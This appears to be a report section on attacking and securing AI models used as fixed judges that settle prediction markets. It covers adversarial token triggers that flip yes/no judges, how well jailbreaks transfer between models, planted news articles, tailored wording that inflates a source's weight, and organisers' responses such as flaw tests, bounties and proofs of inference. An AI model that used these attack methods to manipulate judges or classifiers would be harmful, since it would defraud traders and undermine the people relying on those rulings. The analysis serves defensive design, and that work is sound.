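Judges that answer yes or no can also be attacked. *Auditing the Gatekeepers*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a tool that attacks models that allow or block content. The tool tests short pieces of text, many of them ordinary formatting symbols, and measures how each one changes the judge's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no". It got past the judges, some of which had more than 70 billion parameters, 99 percent of the time.

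Retraining the judges on these examples could cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero, according to Unit 42, but a frozen judge can't be retrained. The organiser could instead remove formatting from all evidence before the judge sees it and include this step in the public commitment. That wouldn't stop every attack, because some effective triggers were ordinary phrases. Unit 42 doesn't name the judges or say how many cases it tested, and its parent company sells products against such attacks. The 99 percent figure therefore shows that some judges are very vulnerable, but not how vulnerable a typical one is.

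### How often an attack works on another model

Naming the judge can hurt an organiser only if some attacks work better on some models than on others. The best evidence on this comes from Dziemian and colleagues, who reran 2,679 successful attacks from their contest, testing each on the model it had originally worked against and on the others.

| Model the attack first fooled | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
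|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% (same model) | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B (open-weight) | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Attacks that fooled a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too, but the reverse was rare. How much attackers gain from knowing the judge's name therefore depends on which model the organiser chooses.

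If the judge is Claude Opus 4.5 and an attacker who doesn't know this practises on Qwen, their article will almost certainly fail. If they practise on Opus because it is the strongest candidate, their article has at least a 44 percent chance of succeeding on whichever of the 13 models is the judge, only slightly below the 50 percent or so they could expect on Opus itself. Hiding the name therefore does little to stop an attacker who can break the strongest model, but it does more against one who can't or who spends all their effort on the wrong model.

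Two features of the contest probably make transfer look easier than it is. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for the next, so some attacks had already worked on several models. The 44 attacks that fooled Opus also came from at most 13 scenarios, and any model may be easy to fool in those scenarios. A fairer test would compare attacks on strong and weak models within the same scenario.

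Attacks can also carry over between versions from the same company, though less often. Of the 2,679 attacks, 45 percent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of the difference arises because only the older model had been in the contest. Thomas and colleagues likewise found that most of their prompt tricks failed on the next model. An organiser who kept changing to the latest version would make many prepared attacks fail, but about 430 of the attacks in this collection still worked on the newer model.

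Other sources report transfer in cases where the contest found little. The earlier contest's attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which weren't part of it. The description of CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* mentions jailbreaks from small open-weight models that "transferred straight to frontier systems", but gives no success rate. Dziemian and colleagues measured average attacks, but a professional attacker would keep only the best. One attack template in their contest, with slight changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

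### What each kind of access adds

An attacker can use an open-weight judge's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output, but this has helped less than one might expect. One well-known method takes 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512) to tune a short string of text. Nasr and colleagues consider such methods unreliable and recommend searching with ordinary text instead. They attacked one defence both ways, and succeeded 96 percent of the time with gradients and 98 percent with a method that needed only the model's output probabilities and a classifier's scores.

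Davies reports that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones, but that figure probably exaggerates the danger to an AI judge. As UK AISI explains, anyone can cheaply retrain a downloaded model so that it stops refusing harmful requests, or switch off the monitoring around it. Neither helps an attacker in the bridge market, because the organiser runs the original weights and the hash would reveal an altered copy. An open-weight judge mainly helps attackers by letting them practise in private for as long as they like.

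An attacker with unlimited queries to a hosted model can do almost as well. The search in the first table used only the target model's text and actions, so it would work on any model the public can pay to use.

An attacker who can make few or no queries has to rely on attacks that worked elsewhere. Those may be enough against a weak judge. In *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, researchers tried a selection of proven attacks from the contest on each model, and within ten attempts most models showed nearly every forbidden behaviour. By contrast, only 2.5 percent of the attacks that Dziemian and colleagues reran on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. If each attempt independently had that chance, an attacker would succeed at least once about 22 percent of the time with ten attempts and about 92 percent of the time with 100. An attacker who can get only one article into a newspaper would have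 a single 2.5 percent chance.

Limiting queries can protect a strong judge far more than shortening the notice period, because most successful searches for inputs that fool it are brief. Limiting queries is possible only if nobody can download the judge or buy access to it.

### Evidence that would mislead any judge

Some attacks require no knowledge of any AI model. One example is the edited map of Myrnohrad, which a16z crypto treats as an alleged manipulation. The weather sensor in Gensyn's Paris example is even further removed from the model. If someone warms the thermometer, the official record contains a false temperature, and even a careful judge who reads that record correctly will give the wrong answer.

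An attacker can prepare these attacks without knowing which model will be used, as long as they know the source. A long notice period may help more with this than with searching for a flaw in the model. Finding a wording that works can take minutes, but befriending a journalist, getting access to a website, or learning who can edit a map may take weeks.

*Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a post on the Ethereum research forum, puts a limit on what one false source can achieve. It assumes that a model forms its estimate *P* of an event's probability as a weighted average:

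P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here *pᵢ* is the probability based on source *i* alone, *wᵢ* is the weight the model gives that source, and the weights add up to 1. An attacker who controls source *i* can change *pᵢ* by at most 1, so they can change *P* by at most *wᵢ*. With *n* equally weighted sources, that limit is 1/*n*.

The bridge market has three sources. Suppose the model weights them equally and rules "yes" when *P* is above 50 percent. If the bridge is plainly closed, all three sources suggest 0, and a planted article in one of them raises *P* to only 33 percent, so the ruling is still "no". But if one lane has opened to buses and each source suggests 40 percent, the planted article raises *P* to (0.4 + 0.4 + 1)/3, or 60 percent, and changes the ruling to "yes". A few extra sources therefore protect well when the facts are clear, but poorly in the disputed cases where people most need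 a judge.

The limit also depends on the sources being independent. If the second newspaper copies the planted story from the first, *P* rises to 67 percent even though the bridge is closed. One reader of the post objected that the number of websites reporting something doesn't show that it's true. Another argued that a designer who has to list trusted sources could use those sources without a model. That would work for a temperature, but a person or a model still has to decide whether a bus lane counts as public traffic.

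The formula also shows how a plain lie differs from a tailored input. A plain lie changes only *pᵢ*, the content of one source, so that source's weight limits its effect whichever model is the judge. A tailored input can change the weights as well. If its wording makes the model treat the planted article as more authoritative than the ministry's website, the article's weight might rise from a third to 60 percent, which would be enough to change a clear "no" to "yes". An attacker needs to practice on the named model, or on one that reacts like it, to find such wording.

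The Manchester and Bern audit of chatbots suggests that plain lies often fail. If the judge searches for its own evidence, the attacker also has to make sure it finds the planted page. Knowing the search tool in advance would help with that, perhaps more than knowing the model.

### An experiment on advance notice

No published study appears to have compared attackers who knew which model version would decide with attackers who didn't. The nearest comparison, by Nasr and colleagues, varied what attackers knew about a defence. The defence, one of 12 they attacked, runs an agent a second time with a hidden prompt and checks whether it behaves the same way. On Llama 3.3 70B, their search succeeded 76 percent of the time with no information about the defence and 95 percent with full details. In both cases the attacker could practise on the defended system, but an attacker who doesn't know which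 model will decide can't do that.

An experiment could measure the effect directly. Researchers would write fictional disputes with known answers, such as whether an invented bridge opened on time, and a file of honest news reports for each. They would choose five frozen models of different strength and draw one at random to judge each dispute. Participants could add one article to one of the permitted sources and would win money if the judge gave the wrong ruling.

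The researchers would assign participants at random to five groups:

| Group | What participants know about the judge | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its exact version | One day |
| 2 | Its exact version | Two months |
| 3 | A list of the five candidates | One day |
| 4 | A list of the five candidates | Two months |
| 5 | Nothing, and they may not test on any model | One day |

Everyone would see the prompt, the settings and the sources. The first four groups would each get the same number of practice runs, for example 2,000, to divide among the five models as they liked, so that no group could win only because it had more attempts. After the deadline, the researchers would add new honest reports that no participant had seen and run the judge as the commitment prescribes. They would also run it on files without a planted article to measure how often it errs when there is no attack.

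Comparing group 1 with group 3, and group 2 with group 4, would show how much knowing the version name helps an attacker. Comparing group 1 with group 2 would show how much having two months helps an attacker who knows the name. Group 5 would show how often a well-written lie succeeds without any tuning. The researchers could then run every article on all five models to measure transfer, and on a panel of models to see how many attacks a majority vote would stop.

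If knowing the model's name raised the success rate from 30 to 50 percent, a study with about 90 articles per group would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent, which is more likely with a strong judge, would take about 430 articles per group. Each article should come from a different person, because a few skilled participants can otherwise produce most of the successes, as happened in the contest Dziemian and colleagues ran.

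Dziemian and colleagues' contest already had much of the necessary setup. It gave each participant a different set of false names for the models, so people could practise on a model without knowing which one it was. Dziemian and colleagues hope to hold new contests every quarter. They could add a judging task to one of them, tell half the participants which model will decide, and let the other half practise on all the candidates.

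## What to do when a flaw is found after the commitment

Traders can rely on a public commitment because nobody can change it, but software usually stays secure because developers repair the flaws that people find. A flaw discovered in the bridge market's judge in August will still be there in October unless somebody is allowed to replace the judge, and that person would regain some of the power that the commitment took away.

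Writing for a16z crypto, Andrew Hall promises "no rule changes mid-flight, no discretionary judgment calls", but he also leaves it to people to update the defaults and deal with obviously wrong answers. Updating the defaults is harmless, because a platform can use a new judge for new contracts without changing existing ones. Correcting an answer in a running contract is harder, because it changes how existing bets pay out.

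### A flaw published two months before settlement

Suppose that on 1 August 2027 a researcher publishes a paragraph that changes the named model's ruling from "no" to "yes" in half of all trials when added to an ordinary news report about an unopened bridge. By then construction is behind schedule, and "yes" trades at 10 cents. One trader holds 20,000 "yes" contracts that cost $7,000 and are now worth $2,000.

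The organiser has four options, and this trader could gain from any of them.

| Response | Who decides the outcome | Who gains | Possible gain for this trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | The named model | Holders of "yes", the answer the flaw produces | $1,800 |
| Void the contract | The organiser, unless a rule does | Whoever is losing | $5,000 |
| Switch to a substitute | The new model, and whoever chose it | Whoever its reading of the contract favours | $4,000 |
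| Send the case to people | The reviewers | Whoever can persuade or bribe them | $2,000 for every 10 points added to the chance of "yes" |

If the organiser proceeds, traders have to allow for an attack. Suppose they think there is a one-in-five chance that somebody gets the paragraph into a permitted source. The chance of a "yes" ruling is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.19, and the trader can sell for $3,800. A trader who found the flaw could therefore profit by publishing it, without planting the paragraph.

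If the organiser cancels every trade and returns the money, the trader gets back the full $7,000. Any flaw that voids the contract would have this effect, even one that no newspaper would ever report. The organiser could instead pay everyone the average price from the week before the flaw was reported. The trader would then get only $2,000, although they could try to push the price up before reporting the flaw. Traders who correctly predicted the delay would lose part of their winnings.

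The $4,000 gain from a switch assumes that the bridge has another 20 percent chance of opening only to buses, and that the substitute counts this as an opening while the named model doesn't. An organiser who chooses the substitute in August can choose it because it counts a buses-only opening.

Human reviewers can go and see whether cars are using the bridge, whatever the newspapers say. This makes them a good choice when the facts are visible, but they are less useful when the dispute is over interpretation, such as whether opening only a bus lane counts. They may also have bets on the outcome, as many UMA voters do.

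### Rules that limit abuse

The organiser can reduce all four gains by stating in the original commitment how it will respond to a flaw. The rules must require more than the discovery of a flaw to trigger that response. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a patient trader could probably always find something to report.

The condition for dropping the judge could be a test. On opening day, the organiser writes 200 invented cases in which the right answer is "no", divides them into two sets of 100, and posts a hash of each set. When someone reports an input, the organiser adds it to each case and runs the judge on them. The organiser drops the judge if at least 20 rulings change in each set.

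An input that reverses 30 percent of rulings would pass a single set about 99 percent of the time, and one that reverses 10 percent would pass about 0.2 percent of the time. The second set guards against people who submit many weak inputs. With 500 inputs that each reverse 10 percent of rulings, the chance that at least one passes the first set is about 63 percent, but the chance that any passes both is only about 0.2 percent. The organiser has to keep the cases secret until settlement, or people could tune their inputs to them. Traders therefore have to trust the organiser's count until then. A deposit that the organiser forfeits for a false count would help.

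The commitment should also name the substitute, so that traders can test both models before they bet. If the two agree about bus lanes and other borderline cases, a trader has little to gain from a switch. But a fixed substitute gives attackers a second model to study. Someone who secretly knows of a flaw in the substitute could report a flaw in the first judge to get it replaced. The organiser could make that harder by saving copies of the sources and then drawing the substitute by lot from several models.

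After a deadline, say 1 September, the organiser does not replace the judge, whatever flaws anyone finds. This protects the market during the weeks when traders know best who is losing and have the most to gain from a disruption. A researcher who published a flaw on 15 September would mostly help attackers, so the organiser should accept late reports privately, pay for them, and publish them after settlement.

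Gensyn suggests a dispute ladder. A cheap model rules first, any party that objects can pay to have a more expensive model decide, and token holders vote only as a last resort. The fee discourages idle challenges, but a trader who stands to gain $5,000 would pay a large fee.

The organiser could also keep the judge and lower the share of votes needed to overturn its rulings, following Gensyn's formula for a higher error rate. But a bettor could then time the report of a flaw to lower that threshold.

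For the bridge market, a sensible order would be to try the named substitute first, then human reviewers if the substitute fails the same test, then a payout at the earlier price if the reviewers can't agree. A grant round has no visible fact for reviewers to check, so the choice of substitute matters more there.

### Whether a reward can compete with the prize

A reward gives people a reason to report a flaw instead of exploiting it. In the earlier example, an attacker who bought 20,000 contracts at the start of the market could expect a profit of about $6,000. Someone who finds the flaw in December 2026 has to keep it secret for ten months, and it loses its value if anyone else reports it first. If the chance of that is 10 percent a month (an invented figure), the chance that nobody else reports it in ten months is 0.9¹⁰, or 35 percent. The flaw is then worth about $2,100 in December, so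 a reward of $2,500 would be worth more. With one month left, the flaw is worth $5,400.

Raising the reward as settlement approaches would encourage people who find flaws early to wait. A flat reward of $6,000 from the first day avoids this, because waiting brings no extra money and someone else may report the flaw first.

Rewards in larger markets may not need to be as large as one would expect from the trading volume. The biggest winner in the $7 million contract on Ukraine's minerals made about $55,000, or 0.8 percent of the volume, and a small trading fee could cover a reward of that size. A judge that serves many markets is a more valuable target, but those markets can all pay into the same reward fund.

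A reward is least likely to tempt someone who already has a large losing bet. If the trader with 20,000 contracts could be sure of planting the paragraph, the chance of "yes" would rise from 10 to 55 percent. That is worth $9,000 to them, more than the $6,000 reward, so the reward would protect the market from this trader only if someone else found the same flaw and reported it. A finder can also profit twice, by buying contracts that will gain from the switch and then claiming the reward. The organiser can refuse to pay people who traded in the market, but anonymous accounts make that hard to enforce.

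Gensyn also mentions secondary markets on the judge's decision. If "the model will say yes" traded at 19 cents while a yes on the bridge traded at 10 cents in a market with human judges, somebody might know of a flaw. The price gap could warn the organiser even if nobody claimed the reward.

### When the provider withdraws the model

An organiser who wants to proceed also needs the model to remain available. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, three months for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews. But it gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, which it plans to shut down on 14 January 2027. It also reserves the right to give less notice for safety or compliance reasons. A serious published flaw might be such a reason, so the company could withdraw the judge just after the organiser decides to keep it.

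Anthropic's promised 60 days' notice applies only on the platforms it operates. Amazon Bedrock and the Google-managed version of Google Cloud set their own retirement dates, so a commitment should name the platform as well as the model. Google Cloud blocks new users from a model one month before it retires, which could stop a trader from checking the judge while the organiser can still run it.

Google sometimes redirects requests for an old model to a newer one. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, released on 13 October 2026, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. Google said on 18 September that it would keep serving the Gemini 2.5 models "until further notice". On 2 November it announced the end of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and since 1 December requests for that model have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An organiser who missed these notices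 could settle a market with the wrong model. Anthropic's system returns an error for a retired model, which at least makes the problem obvious.

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* promises to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. Anthropic still retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number. The stored weights would allow a later rerun, but only if Anthropic agrees. OpenAI says some customers may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, which might suit a platform with many open markets. For a single small market, an open-weight model is the safer choice.

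### Checking which model ran

Even a dated name may not identify everything that affects a hosted model's answer. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) repeatedly sent the same request to six OpenAI model names over two months. OpenAI returned a code with each reply to identify the system configuration, and they recorded 69,600 codes in all. The most stable name, a GPT-4o snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and the most common appeared in only 18.8 percent of its replies. The codes also reflect hardware and software, so the experiment doesn't show that OpenAI changed any weights. But traders couldn't use the codes to confirm that the weights had stayed the same, and OpenAI's newer interface doesn't include the codes.

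Companies that host other developers' open-weight models may not run the advertised weights. Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models and found that 11 gave answers statistically incompatible with the original weights (*One Token Is Enough*, 2026). A host can save money by storing the weights with less precision, a method called quantization.

Small differences in results don't always mean that a host has cheated. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that results can also vary with the number of requests a chip processes together, so other customers' traffic could change a close ruling about the bridge.

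An organiser can check a host by repeating the run on a trusted copy of the model and allowing for small differences. *DiFR* (2025) reports that this detects 4-bit quantization almost perfectly from 300 tokens of output. The organiser could get that much text by having the judge write out its reasons. In a very close case, though, a dishonest operator could probably rerun the judge until it gave the preferred answer and still pass the check.

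Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. The chip signs each answer together with a report of the exact software and weights it loaded, and any change to either produces a different report. Ristea and Mavroudis say that commercial AI services still lack the key management this needs. The provider also has to take part, and a provider that controls the whole reporting system could still deceive outsiders.

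A cryptographic proof doesn't require trust in the hardware. Solberg's system, Sable, replaces a model's arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that always gives the same result, and proves every step. On one graphics chip, a proof for Qwen2.5-32B covering 4,096 word fragments takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents. A proof covering 16,384 fragments, enough for several news articles, costs 28 cents. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds for a model with only 7 billion parameters, and proposes a much faster check with larger proof files.

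The cost would hardly matter to a market that needs one ruling, but Sable has other limits. The smaller proof is a 135-megabyte file that takes 19 seconds to check. Enough proofs would reveal the weights, so the system suits only open-weight models. The whole-number version also chooses a different next word fragment from the original at 13.7 percent of positions in a test text, so the organiser would have to name that version in the commitment, and traders would have to test it instead of the original.

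Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the weights hidden. Solberg reports that Anthropic demonstrated it on a version of Meta's Llama 4 with 400 billion parameters. By default, each proof covers only the next word fragment after an input of 1,024 fragments, or perhaps 750 words. It could prove a one-word ruling on a short file, but not the ruling of a judge that reads several articles and reasons at length. *Maverick* (2026) reports that each such proof takes 58.8 seconds to make and about 21 seconds to check. It proposes a less demanding method in which the user's own computer does the checking and the server does no extra work. Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026) proposes proofs for hosted models that wouldn't require providers to change how they run the models.

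### A lesson from unchangeable smart contracts

Ethereum's users faced a similar conflict in 2016. The DAO was an investment fund that had raised about $150 million and was run by a smart contract nobody could edit. In June, programmers publicly described the kind of flaw it contained. About a week later, someone used the flaw to take cryptocurrency worth more than $50 million. The contract's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, and in July most of Ethereum's users adopted a change to the whole blockchain that returned the money. A minority refused to undo what the contract had done, and their unaltered version still runs as Ethereum Classic.

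Such reversals have happened since. In 2019 a faulty exchange rate let traders profit at the expense of the Synthetix protocol, and the trades were later undone, as Gensyn recounts. Many newer smart contracts let their owners replace the code after a public delay, so users who object can withdraw their money first. A named substitute and a deadline would give the bridge market a similar arrangement.

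The comparison fails in two ways. A depositor who leaves before a change can usually withdraw the full deposit, but a trader has to find a buyer after the news has moved the price. Programmers can often fix a few faulty lines and test the result, but retraining a model to remove one weakness may change its rulings on honest evidence.

An attacker's gain is also harder to establish with a frozen judge than it was with The DAO, where anyone could see on the blockchain how much money had left. Traders who suspect a planted article can rerun the judge without it and see whether the ruling changes. But removing an honest report of the bridge's opening could change the ruling too, so someone still has to find out which article was true.
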